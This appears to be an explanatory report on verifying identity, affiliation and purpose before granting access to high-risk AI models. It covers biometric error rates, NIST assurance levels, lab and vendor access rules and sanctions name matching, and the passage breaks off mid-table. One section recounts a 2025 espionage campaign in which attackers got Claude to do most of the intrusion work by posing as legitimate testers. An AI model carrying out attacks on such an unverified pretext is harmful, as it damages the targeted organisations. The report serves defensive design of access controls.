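Face comparison software turns each portrait into a set of numbers, calculates how similar the two sets are, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST requires that the software wrongly match two different people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, and wrongly reject the true holder no more than once in 100.

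The best products easily meet this. DHS had 1,632 volunteers take selfies on three models of phone and tested how well 16 products matched the selfies to identity documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the most accurate product, Paravision's, made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000. But the products varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 met all of DHS's minimum standards, while three rejected more than half of genuine users.

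Most of those comparisons paired people at random, which makes false matches less likely than they would be in real fraud. When DHS paired people of similar demographics, the median system made false matches about 11 times as often. At that rate, a system at NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 comparisons would make about one in 900. This is still low, and much lower than the error rate for documents, but only seven of the 16 systems performed acceptably on these harder pairs.

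### What a stricter threshold costs

A company that raises the threshold will get fewer false matches but reject more genuine holders. NIST describes the same trade-off for software that searches a whole database for one face.

*ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) gives figures for a matcher small enough to run on a smart card. It is much weaker than the leading commercial products, which makes the trade-off easy to see. At one threshold, it wrongly accepted 8.4% of impostors and wrongly rejected 8.4% of genuine users. At a stricter one, it accepted 1% of impostors but rejected 16.4% of genuine users. If 10,000 honest people and 100 impostors applied, the results would be roughly:

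| Threshold | Honest people rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 840 | 8 |
| Stricter | 1,640 | 1 |

The stricter setting keeps out seven more impostors but also turns away 800 more honest people. That may be worth it for a tier that unlocks attack tools, if rejected applicants can get help from a human, but it would not be worth it for everyday code review.

Better face-matching software rejects fewer honest people at a strict threshold. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a system that ranked only 112th of more than 350 in one part of NIST's benchmark. At a threshold that allowed one false match in a million, it rejected 1.08% of pairs of photographs of the same person, which is equivalent to 108 of every 10,000 honest applicants. However, the photographs in that part of the benchmark came from border crossings,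 and an applicant's selfie may be of worse quality.

Image quality can affect a face check's error rate as much as the match threshold does. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) describes a drone that responds only to its authorised operator. On carefully chosen still photographs, its face check rejected the operator 0.32% of the time. On the drone's own video, it rejected the operator 7.3% of the time at the same threshold and 35.1% at a stricter one. A selfie taken at arm's length is much easier to match, but the study shows why a company should measure errors on pictures like the ones its applicants send. The company also can't assume that software will meet a specified error rate. In an earlier DHS test, most systems had trouble with thresholds set to hit a target false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote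 IDV shows range in performance*.

Companies may ask people to review the software's matches, but they should expect less from this check when they set a stricter match threshold. As the threshold rises, the false matches that remain are pairs of people who look more alike. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that reviewers found such pairs progressively harder to tell apart.

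### Checking that a live person is present

Face comparison can't distinguish a live applicant from a picture of them, so companies add a liveness test. In an active test, the applicant has to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the image. For remote checks, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts get past the test.

DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems. Three of the active ones met its minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of the passive ones did. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for three of the better systems:

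| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, from Paravision | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active, probably from Idemia | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Active, vendor not named | 0% | About 6% |

The last system stopped every attack in the test, though that doesn't prove that no attack could succeed. The passive system took 2.3 seconds and the Idemia system took 23, so a better check doesn't have to be slower or more annoying.

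Honest applicants have to pass every check, so small error rates add up. Suppose the document check wrongly rejects 10% of them, the face comparison 1% and the liveness test 5%. If those errors are unrelated, about 15% are rejected on the first attempt (1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95). Real products can come close to that rate. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested commercial products from five vendors with 3,991 people, who photographed their identity card and took a selfie. One product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

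The rates can't simply be multiplied for impostors, because different impostors face different obstacles. Someone who uses a stolen passport has to get past the face comparison and the liveness test. A forged document may carry the impostor's own portrait, so detection depends mostly on the document check, which is the least accurate of the three. An AI company would therefore probably gain more from reading document chips or consulting issuers' records than from buying a slightly better face matcher.

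Letting people retry a document check helps those who took a blurry photograph, but it also gives impostors more chances to pass. If the check accepts 10% of fakes and attempts are independent, an impostor has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts. Companies should limit attempts by the same person and send repeated failures to a trained reviewer.

### Generated documents and faces

Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers increasingly use generative AI to fake documents and faces, and insert these fakes into the connection between the applicant's device and the company's software. They consider every form of remote proofing vulnerable in some way, including live video calls with a human agent. They say liveness tests and live document capture make such attacks harder but don't cover every case.

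They give no figure for how much generated media has raised error or attack rates. The DHS liveness results don't provide one either, because they measure how well software resists fakes presented to a camera, and inserted media bypasses the camera. A system that accepts 1.7% of attacks in that test might accept a much lower or higher share of attacks that use inserted media.

AI companies can ask identity providers for better evidence that their software detects forgeries. NIST requires these providers to test the software on forged and genuine media, record which kinds of forgery they used and how many the software missed, and show the results on request to organisations that rely on them. A company choosing a provider should ask how recent the forgeries were, since a low miss rate on last year's fakes may not show how well the software detects newer ones. The company could also raise its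 most sensitive tiers to level 3, where the applicant appears in front of equipment that the provider controls. That would be expensive for thousands of individual security researchers, but reasonable for the few people who use a model to run penetration tests on power grids.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Both companies use Persona, an identity verification firm. Anthropic asks individuals for an original, physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. It may also ask for a live selfie. It does not accept photocopies, student cards, employee badges or any digital identity documents.

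OpenAI requires individuals who want access to its Daybreak security programme to verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists the evidence used as a government document, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the state of the applicant's device. OpenAI refuses anyone whose verification shows they are under 18. It also requires individuals to log in with a physical security key, which protects the account after the identity check but doesn't strengthen the check itself.

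On the NIST scale, one photographed document meets the evidence requirement for level 1 but not level 2. Even a passport doesn't meet level 2 unless Persona reads its chip, which neither company mentions. Level 1 also requires checking the applicant's details against an authoritative or credible source. OpenAI's know-your-customer checks might include this, but Anthropic doesn't mention it. Device signals are useful against fraud, but NIST treats them as an addition to the evidence, so they don't raise the level. Neither company asks individuals to appear at a supervised site, which rules out level 3.

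Level 1 seems low for software that can break into corporate networks, although the companies also judge the applicant's work and monitor what approved users do, while NIST's levels cover only identity. Level 2 would be easy to meet. Persona could read the chip in an applicant's passport. For applicants without one, the company could check a phone account as well as the driving licence, confirming with the network that the account belongs to the applicant and sending a code to it. NIST counts the account as fair evidence and the licence as strong evidence, which together are enough for level 2.

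Anthropic does not accept mobile driving licences, which makes sense for a process built around photographs. NIST ranks these licences as superior because they carry a digital signature, but Anthropic would have to verify that signature electronically, and a photograph of a mobile licence shows only a picture on a screen. If Anthropic adopted electronic verification, it should accept them.

Verification systems can also fail without any forgery. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and invited their holders to reapply. To limit such disruption, a company has to know how it checked each person. NIST requires providers to record the type and issuer of the evidence and the methods they used. These records would let a company recheck only the people who went through the faulty step.

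### Verifying an organisation

NIST's levels apply only to people, so an AI company has no equivalent scale for measuring how well it has verified a business. The company must establish whether the business exists, whether the applicant is authorised to act for it, who owns it, and whether it does what it appears to do.

The easiest step is checking that an organisation exists. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and can look these up in an official registry. But many registries are public, so anyone can copy a real firm's details onto a form.

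Anthropic also asks the applicant for an identity document. Together, these checks can establish that Ana Costa is a real person and that a security firm is a real company, but not that she works there or may sign agreements for it. Anthropic's list of required items includes no proof of that authority. If the registry lists her as a director, the AI company can match her document to the listing. Otherwise, it should contact the firm through an address or phone number that it found independently, because an impostor would have supplied their own. For the same reason, NIST requires providers to send posted codes to an address confirmed by an authoritative source.

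It doesn't include beneficial owners either. To find them, a company has to trace the applicant's ownership through every layer. If Costa owns 60% of a parent company and the parent owns half of the applicant, she indirectly owns 30% of the applicant. That is above the 25% threshold that US banks use, but her name may not appear in the applicant's own registration. If a start-up has five equal owners, they each hold 20%, so a bank using this threshold would learn only who runs the business.

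Requiring an ownership chart from every small firm that only wants help analysing malware would be excessive. The requirement makes more sense for Red Team Access and Daybreak Red, where one approval can give a whole team strong offensive help. The AI company should look for the owners in registries and published accounts where it can, since a chart drawn up by the applicant is only an attestation.

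A front company is a business that exists to hide who is behind it or what they are doing. It may have a valid registration, a real director and accurate ownership records, so it can pass each of the earlier checks. The AI company therefore has to look for signs of ordinary business, such as past customers, published accounts, staff and premises. Two of the fraud checks that NIST recommends for individuals also work well for organisations: how long an account has existed, and whether the postal address is a rented mailbox.

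Such signs should lead to questions rather than automatic refusals. In an invented example, 500 businesses apply and five are fronts. Four of the fronts are less than a year old, but so are 60 honest start-ups. Refusing every young business would stop the four fronts but also turn away the 60 start-ups. If the company instead asked all 64 for a customer reference or a video call, most of the start-ups could provide one within a day. A government could still run a front for years until it looked established.

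Verifying an organisation also reveals little about the people who will use the model. OpenAI may do a single review of an enterprise customer instead of verifying individuals. This is practical for a bank with hundreds of security staff, but OpenAI must then rely on the bank to know who they are. For the highest tiers, which have few users, OpenAI could verify each user as well.

### Proving nationality

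A company can verify someone's identity without learning their nationality. NIST's list of core details includes name, date of birth, address and a government-issued number, but not citizenship. A US permanent resident card counts as strong evidence of identity, even though its holder is not a US citizen. US states also issue driving licences to many foreign residents.

A passport is usually good evidence that the holder is a citizen of the country that issued it. A birth certificate can also prove citizenship in countries that grant citizenship by birth, but it has no photo, so the company needs a second document linking the certificate to the applicant. A national identity card does not always prove citizenship, because some countries also issue them to foreign residents.

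It is easier for a company to limit a model to US citizens than to exclude the citizens of one particular country. Applicants can prove US citizenship with a US passport. But many people have two nationalities, so a French passport doesn't show that its holder isn't also a citizen of the excluded country. To rule that out, the company would have to rely on the applicant's word or on government records that it probably can't see.

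The order that briefly shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals. A company could start preparing for another such order by recording nationality whenever it reads a passport. NIST allows providers to collect details beyond those needed to verify identity, but only after assessing the privacy risk.

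## Verifying affiliation and purpose

An applicant can prove who she is and still lie about why she wants the model. To judge her purpose, a reviewer has to break her explanation into claims that other people can confirm.

Suppose an applicant says she needs help writing exploits for a bank's annual security test. She is making at least four claims: she works for a testing firm, the bank has hired the firm, the bank has authorised this test, and the test needs exploits that the public model refuses to write. A reviewer can check the first three with the firm and the bank, and can judge the fourth from knowledge of the field. She is also claiming that she will use the model only for this test, and no document can confirm that. Evidence of purpose shows that a legitimate use exists, but the reviewer has to infer that it is the use she intends.

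### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is stronger when it is hard to fabricate, which depends largely on who controls it. This is a rough ranking of seven common kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What faking it would take | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The applicant | A signature | Whether any of it is true |
| Applicant's website | The applicant | A few days' work | Whether the business has customers |
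| Employer's confirmation | The employer | A dishonest or careless employer | Whether the employer knows about this particular use |
| Professional certificate | The certifying body | Passing the exam or borrowing a holder's name | What the holder will do with the skill |
| Public record of past work | Publishers, clients and others | Years of real work or a stolen identity | What the applicant will do next |
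| Funded project | The funder | A proposal good enough to win money | Whether the model is for this project |
| Biosafety officer's approval | The institution's safety office | A real laboratory and a project the officer has reviewed | What happens outside the project |

Evidence that is hard to fake doesn't always show much about purpose. A certificate in offensive security shows only that the holder can attack networks, which some criminals can also do. An employer's letter that names the project and the systems involved is easier to forge but more relevant to purpose. Grants and biosafety approvals are both hard to fake and relevant to purpose. They also usually predate the application for AI access, so they weren't created to support it.

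Anthropic similarly tells its security applicants that it prefers links its reviewers can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and an applicant's own website counts only for some items, such as a description of its testing services. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

Computer security has no biosafety officer. The nearest equivalent is written permission from whoever owns the systems under test.

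### What Anthropic requires of red teams

Applicants for Defense Access mostly describe their own work, and Anthropic verifies who they are. Red Team Access requires more evidence, because it removes most of the restrictions on attacking networks. The evidence required depends on the kind of organisation.

An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses, must supply all of the following:

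- proof that the organisation has a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid scheme for rewarding people who report flaws that has run for at least 12 months;
- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size;
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance;
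- testers' certificates, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted internal test report.

An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), authority to assign numbers in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw.

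A smaller firm with none of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference, redacted test report or redacted statement of work. A statement of work sets out what a client has hired the firm to do.

The proofs listed for established firms differ in strength. Accreditation means that a body has examined how the firm works, whereas a CVE credit shows that the firm found a flaw and someone recorded it. If any one proof is enough, the list guarantees only as much as its weakest item. Anthropic warns that meeting a list doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask for more. They could reasonably ask a firm that offers only a CVE credit for a client reference as well.

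Anthropic accepts either a client reference or a redacted report, but the reference is better evidence of purpose because a reviewer can call the client and ask what the firm did. A redacted report may hide the client's name, often for good reasons of confidentiality, and then the reviewer can judge only whether the document looks like real work.

The in-house team's confirmation about authorised tests is an attestation, but the organisation making it also owns the systems the team will attack, so relying on it is less of a weakness than it seems. Anthropic also asks every Red Team applicant to attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its testers use and restricts outbound network traffic.

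For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems, and they must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. The second requirement is a good test of need because someone who does the work can name a task that the model refused, while someone who only wants the most permissive tier may struggle to.

### NTI's checks for biological tools

Carter and Butchello set out practices for each of their four risk levels, and each level adds to the one below. They offer the practices as guidance and expect developers to adapt them.

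| Level of check | What the reviewer adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | An automated check of an email address or phone number, and a link to a relevant institution or group |
| 3 | A phone or video call or a government identity document; evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community; training on preventing misuse, if a course exists |
| 4 | Evidence of a specific project, such as grant documents, institutional oversight, or confirmation from someone else at the institution who knows the plans |

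Level 2 is easy to pass because an institutional email address shows only that the institution gave someone an account, and students and visitors often have accounts too. At level 3, the reviewer can look for publications, conference appearances or an ORCID record (a researcher's entry in an international register). For someone in industry, the reviewer can check whether the company's public mission fits the tool.

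The reviewer examines the project itself only at level 4. Most of Anthropic's Red Team evidence corresponds to level 3, since it concerns the organisation's standing and skill rather than any particular test. The difference makes some sense because a laboratory may spend years on one grant, while a busy red team may run dozens of tests a year and would have to submit paperwork for each at level 4.

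At levels 2 and 3, Carter and Butchello let a reviewer accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. This helps legitimate users at new or poorly funded institutions, and one of their interviewees wanted a human to make these decisions for that reason. But an explanation comes from the applicant, so it belongs near the bottom of the ranking. It is worth more in a live conversation than on a form, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a plausible research plan. In conversation, a reviewer who knows the field can ask why the applicant chose one virus over another, or what went wrong in the last experiment.

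### What OpenAI takes on trust

In its general biology programme, OpenAI relies largely on attestations for anything beyond identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The person who signs declares that the organisation has approved the application internally. The organisation agrees to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim, the organisation generally has to cover OpenAI's costs.

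These promises are useful in an honest organisation because they make somebody responsible for watching over access. They do much less to stop a dishonest organisation, which is the kind that worries OpenAI most. A university has money, lawyers and a reputation, so it will hesitate to sign something false. A front company with no assets has nothing to lose by lying, and its promise to cover OpenAI's costs means little when it can close the next day.

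For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also reviews the organisation itself. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), reviewers consider whether the organisation has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance, and the ability to control who uses it. Companies and universities also go through business verification and compliance screening. Selected government bodies have a separate route for approved work such as biodefence and preparing for epidemics.

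According to OpenAI, the current process requires a verified member with authority to represent the organisation to apply, and a verified owner or administrator to accept the terms separately before access begins. If these are two different people, an employee who wants access for private purposes has to get a colleague to take part, or at least not to ask questions.

A mistaken approval matters a great deal for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 because OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats controlled access as the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors its use, but no automated system blocks unsafe answers as the model produces them.

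Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports how often three models refused questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8%, the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research 9.4%, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, 29.2%. The last two have the same weights, so the gap between them comes from the limits OpenAI sets on their answers, not from extra training in biology. An organisation with a convincing but false account of its purpose would get past many of those limits.

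### Letting institutions vouch

An institution vouches for an applicant by confirming that it knows them and answering for the proposed use. The first part of Feldman and colleagues' scheme relies on vouching. Researchers who want to use a biological tool apply through their own university, hospital, company or government laboratory, which confirms who they are, what job they do and that the proposed use is legitimate. The tool's host accepts endorsements only from institutions on its list.

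The host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, publicly funded research under regular oversight, or a good record with earlier users. The requirements rise with the risk of the tool, so many institutions might get access to a small protein model but only a few to one that designs whole genomes.

An independent researcher can ask an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor vets the person and the project, submits the request and oversees the work. Feldman and colleagues also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk. That seems too harsh on its own, because a university may turn down a stranger just to avoid the paperwork.

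If a researcher misuses a tool, they lose access and the institution's reputation suffers. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users, or ignores misconduct, may lose access for everyone who works there. Hosts would share lists of excluded people and institutions, so a banned university couldn't move to another host.

Vouching leaves the decision to people who know far more about an applicant than an AI company does. A head of department may have worked with the applicant for ten years and can easily ask about the project in person. But this knowledge doesn't ensure that the institution will check carefully.

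Suppose a university vouches for 400 researchers and, on average, one researcher in 10,000 means harm. There is about a 4% chance that at least one of the 400 does. If hosts trace half of all misuse back to the university, it faces about a 2% chance of a sanction. If careful vetting takes three hours per person and stops half of the bad-faith applicants, the university would spend 1,200 hours of staff time to reduce its risk of a sanction from 2% to 1%. Under the Feldman proposal, it would usually lose all access only after repeated failures. An overworked administrator might well sign the forms without careful vetting.

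The university also receives most of the benefit of a generous policy, in papers and grants, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a mistake. It can't see how its researchers use the model, so it may not learn that it vouched for the wrong person until the host tells it. It may also doubt that the host would ban it, because cutting off a major university would punish thousands of honest researchers and the host would lose a customer. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that competition may make hosts reluctant to revoke access, and hope that shared lists will help. But shared lists make a ban more serious, which could make each host more reluctant to be the first to impose one.

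Smaller, more certain penalties would probably work better. A host could suspend a single laboratory after one careless endorsement, require a named official to sign, and occasionally ask that official what they checked. These spot checks would take little effort and quickly expose an office that signs everything.

Feldman and colleagues point to an existing American model, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with certain dangerous organisms and toxins. Institutions register, appoint a responsible official and control access day to day. The government also decides who is legally barred, using security risk assessments that go through the Justice Department, so access does not depend on the institution's judgement alone. Feldman and colleagues suggest federal vetting for the riskiest models, but the voluntary version of their scheme has the host check names against government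 lists, with no comparable investigation of individuals.

### How DNA companies check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They compare each genetic sequence a customer orders with those of known pathogens and toxins. Feldman and colleagues note that US guidance issued in 2024 calls for these companies to verify customers' identities as well as screen their orders.

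The sequence determines how closely the company looks at the customer. Carter and Butchello describe checking the customer's institutional affiliation as best practice for a harmless sequence. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company looks into the customer's identity, scientific background and project. It often also asks for documents showing that the institution is legitimate, and for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, who oversees safe work with hazardous organisms. Covert orders can test how consistently companies follow these practices.

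These checks go further than what Carter and Butchello propose for the most dangerous AI tools. They reason that a tool provides only a design, while a DNA company ships physical material. The argument has some merit, since a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Feldman and colleagues reply that relying on DNA companies alone would leave gaps, because someone could share a design through other channels or have the DNA made abroad.

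The biosafety officer's signature is strong evidence because the officer has independent reasons to know about the project and can refuse approval. A laboratory needs suitable rooms, equipment and trained staff to work with a dangerous virus, and the officer would have to deal with any accident.

AI companies can require the same signature as DNA companies, but they can't copy the whole procedure. A DNA company sees the sequence before it decides, so it can ask about the purpose of that order, whereas an AI company approves an account before anyone knows what the customer will type. A biologist who gains access for a harmless genomics project can ask about something quite different a month later, and the original evidence doesn't show why. The closest equivalent would be for the AI company to ask for a new explanation when the work moves into a more sensitive area.

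### A false account of purpose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who lied about their purpose. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly for important decisions.

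Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators got it to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the attacks as defensive testing. They were eventually detected because of their sustained activity. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

The operators told this story to the model, which had no way to check it. No human reviewer asked them for a contract or called a client, so the case doesn't show how well a purpose check works. It does show that attackers may choose the same story that honest testers tell, so a reviewer can't learn much from whether the story sounds reasonable.

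Anthropic's present requirements for Red Team Access would have made the lie harder to sustain. The group would have needed an organisation with a credible record, which takes time to build, rather than just a claim typed into a chat window. A government could still create one. Contacting the owner of a target system is a stronger check, since none of the 30 organisations would have confirmed ordering a test.

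### An insider with a genuine purpose

An applicant can be dangerous even when every statement in the application is true. A clear example is the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria in the United States. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal.

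The Justice Department closed its investigation in early 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease research institute, had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, so no court tried the case.

The scientific evidence doesn't settle the matter. The FBI concluded that the spores derived from a flask at Ivins's institute. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an expert committee found genetic similarities consistent with this conclusion, but thought the data did not rule out other sources. The committee did not review the detective work and took no position on anyone's guilt. Fox News' *Panel finds no conclusive evidence to identify source of 2001 anthrax attacks* quotes the FBI's reply that the investigation as a whole, not the science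 alone, had decided the case.

If the Justice Department was right, the attacker had a genuine identity and employer, and a professional reason to work with dangerous bacteria. His institute would presumably have vouched for him, and documents about his official work could have been accurate. An insider may also start with an honest purpose and form a harmful one years later, which no check at the time of application could detect.

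AI companies therefore ask customers to control their own insiders. Anthropic's Red Team applicants attest to background checks, and OpenAI's biology customers attest to reviewing who has access. A background check may miss an insider with no history of misconduct.

### Three applicants in a staged review

A reviewer can save work by starting with the applicant's account, then checking public records, then speaking to people, and asking for formal approval of the project only if the tier requires it. The reviewer stops once the evidence is sufficient or a requirement clearly can't be met, so not every applicant has to provide every kind of evidence.

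Consider three hypothetical applicants. A retired virologist with no affiliation wants to use the hosted version of the poultry vaccine-escape model described earlier. A university laboratory wants to download the same model, which its developer has placed at level 4. An eight-month-old security firm wants Red Team Access to develop attack tools on its own test network.

| Stage | Retired virologist | New testing firm | University laboratory |
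|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Account | Wants to compare vaccine strains for a review article | Describes the tools and the tasks Claude refused | Describes a vaccine project and why it needs the full model |
| 2. Records | Has 20 years of papers on bird viruses | Has two certified testers, but no accreditation and too recent a registration | Has relevant papers and a public grant record |
| 3. Conversation | Explains her article on a video call | Not needed | A colleague confirms the plans |
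| 4. Project approval | Not needed | Not needed | The biosafety officer confirms approval |
| Result | Hosted access | Defense Access | Download |

The reviewer can stop after the virologist's video call. A hosted level 4 tool requires an identifiable, legitimate user with a reason to use it, and her publications and answers meet that requirement. The reviewer should confirm that the person on the call wrote the papers, perhaps by writing to an address printed in one of them. If she wanted to download the model, she would need a specific project, ideally with an institution overseeing it. More questions about her career wouldn't establish either, so the reviewer should suggest that she find a sponsor.

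The reviewer stops at the second stage for the testing firm because Anthropic requires a small firm's registration to be at least a year old, and this one is newer. A client reference can't meet that requirement, so there is no reason to call the client. Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it reviews the rest of their application, so the firm can start with Defense Access. It can reapply for Red Team Access in four months, or sooner if it obtains one of the proofs that established firms use.

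The university laboratory goes through all four stages because nobody can take back a downloaded model. The reviewer finds the biosafety officer through the university's directory and asks what the approval covers. If the officer approved work on existing vaccine strains but the application describes making new variants of the virus, the reviewer should hold the application until the laboratory explains the difference. Any approval of the application should cover only this laboratory. OpenAI follows the same rule for GPT-Rosalind, so one laboratory's approval doesn't cover other people at the university just because they have a university email address.

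## Comparing applicants with databases

A company searches databases to confirm what an applicant has said or to exclude people it shouldn't serve. To confirm a claim, it looks for a passport record, company registration or professional certificate that agrees with the form. An impostor tries to produce a match by using a real person's details. To exclude people, the company looks for the applicant on a sanctions list or a list of banned users. Listed people try to avoid a match, and the search also picks up honest people with similar names.

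### What the main databases show

| Database | What a match can show | Who enters the data | Who can correct it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport records | A state issued this document with these details | The issuing government | The passport office, at the holder's request | Details may be years old, and a theft stays unknown until someone reports it |
| Company registries | A company exists and has named certain directors | Mostly the company itself | The company, with a new filing | Directors may have left since the last filing |
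| Credit files | Someone has used this name and address for some time | Lenders and other businesses | The credit agency, after a dispute | Addresses lag behind house moves |
| Sanctions lists | A government has restricted dealings with someone of this name | The government | The government, after a petition | A saved copy misses new entries, and listed addresses may be old |
| Export-control lists | Exports to this organisation need a licence | The government | The government, after a petition | New front companies can appear faster than officials list them |
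| Professional registers | A body has certified someone of this name | The certifying body | The body, at the holder's request | A lapsed certificate may stay visible until the next update |
| Publication records | Someone of this name wrote these papers | Publishers, indexing services and authors | The publisher or service | The affiliation dates from the time of publication |
| Other AI companies' bans | Another company closed this person's account | That company's staff | That company | An entry stays until someone removes it |

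A company registry entry can be little better than an attestation, because the applicant's own firm may have written most of it. Credit files are harder to fake because lenders have money at stake and the history takes years to build, but they work badly for young people and recent immigrants, who may have no credit history. US law also limits who may obtain a credit report and for what purpose, so an AI company would more likely pay an identity service to confirm a name and address than read the whole file.

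Feldman and colleagues recommend three US government lists for exclusion searches: the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export licensing. They would also exclude anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. They favour these criteria because banks exclude customers on objective grounds, without having to judge who seems trustworthy.

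These lists don't name every company that a listed organisation controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for hidden links to organisations on the Entity List. It rates the effectiveness of such enhanced customer checks as medium, and treats them as a screen before a sale, not as ongoing monitoring. An AI company serves the same customer for years, so it should repeat the search when a list or the customer's ownership changes.

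### How software matches records

The simplest method is to compare a unique identifier, such as a passport number or company registration number. This nearly eliminates confusion between people with the same name, although one mistyped digit can cause a search to miss a genuine match. Identifiers work less well for identifying people who should be excluded. The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service includes identity documents, birth dates, birthplaces and citizenship among the fields in a sanctions record, but a listed person may have a newer passport or a second one. Companies therefore search by name as well.

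Names vary in spelling, especially when people write them in another alphabet. The same Arabic name can become Mohamed or Muhammad in Latin letters. Matching software deals with this by scoring how similar two names are. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, offers a public search tool with scores up to 100, for an exact match. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* names the two algorithms behind the score:

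- Jaro-Winkler counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions. It deducts points for letters in a different order and adds a bonus if the names start the same way.
- Soundex compares how names sound. It keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with one digit for each group of similar sounds.

Here is how each algorithm handles three pairs of names on its own, with Jaro-Winkler on a scale of 100:

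| Names | Relationship | Jaro-Winkler score | Soundex codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed, Muhammad | Two spellings of one name | 80 | M530, M530 |
| Gaddafi, Qaddafi | Two spellings of one name | 90 | G310, Q310 |
| Costa, Costas | Different names | 97 | C230, C232 |

A company that used only Jaro-Winkler, with a threshold of 85, would miss Muhammad when it searched for Mohamed, and would flag Ana Costa because of someone called Costas. Soundex avoids both errors, but it doesn't match Qaddafi with Gaddafi because it always keeps the first letter. Using both algorithms catches more spelling variants but also produces more false flags.

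Each company has to choose its own threshold. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one because the facts of each search differ, and told users to rely on their own risk assessments. As with face matching, raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones.

Checking a second fact, such as a date of birth, distinguishes people much better than comparing names more closely. According to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), OFAC's search tool allows approximate matches only in the name field. Commercial software often combines several fields into one score. OpenSanctions, which supplies sanctions data, offers a model that considers conflicts in country, birth date, gender and address. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives its default threshold as 0.7.

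A company can also miss listed people because of how it combines fields. In a check that Experian describes for lenders, an applicant whose name, street address and city all match an entry scores 100, and one who matches only on the full name scores 60. The lender receives a flag for scores of 61 or above. This threshold avoids flagging people who only share a name with someone on the list, but a listed person who has moved to another city would also score 60 and not be flagged.

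A human then has to decide whether a flag is a real match. OFAC tells companies to dismiss a hit if only one part of the name matches, such as the surname. Otherwise, they should compare the full entry with everything they know about the customer, and collect more information if much is missing. If several details agree, they should contact OFAC. OFAC (2015) also recommends talking to its staff before blocking a transaction, unless the match is exact or the company has other evidence that the customer is the listed person. An AI company can likewise hold the application, ask for a date of birth or a second document, and refuse only if the details agree.

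### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access, 10 of them in bad faith. A database search flags 90% of the bad-faith applicants and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-faith applicants (10) | 9 | 1 |
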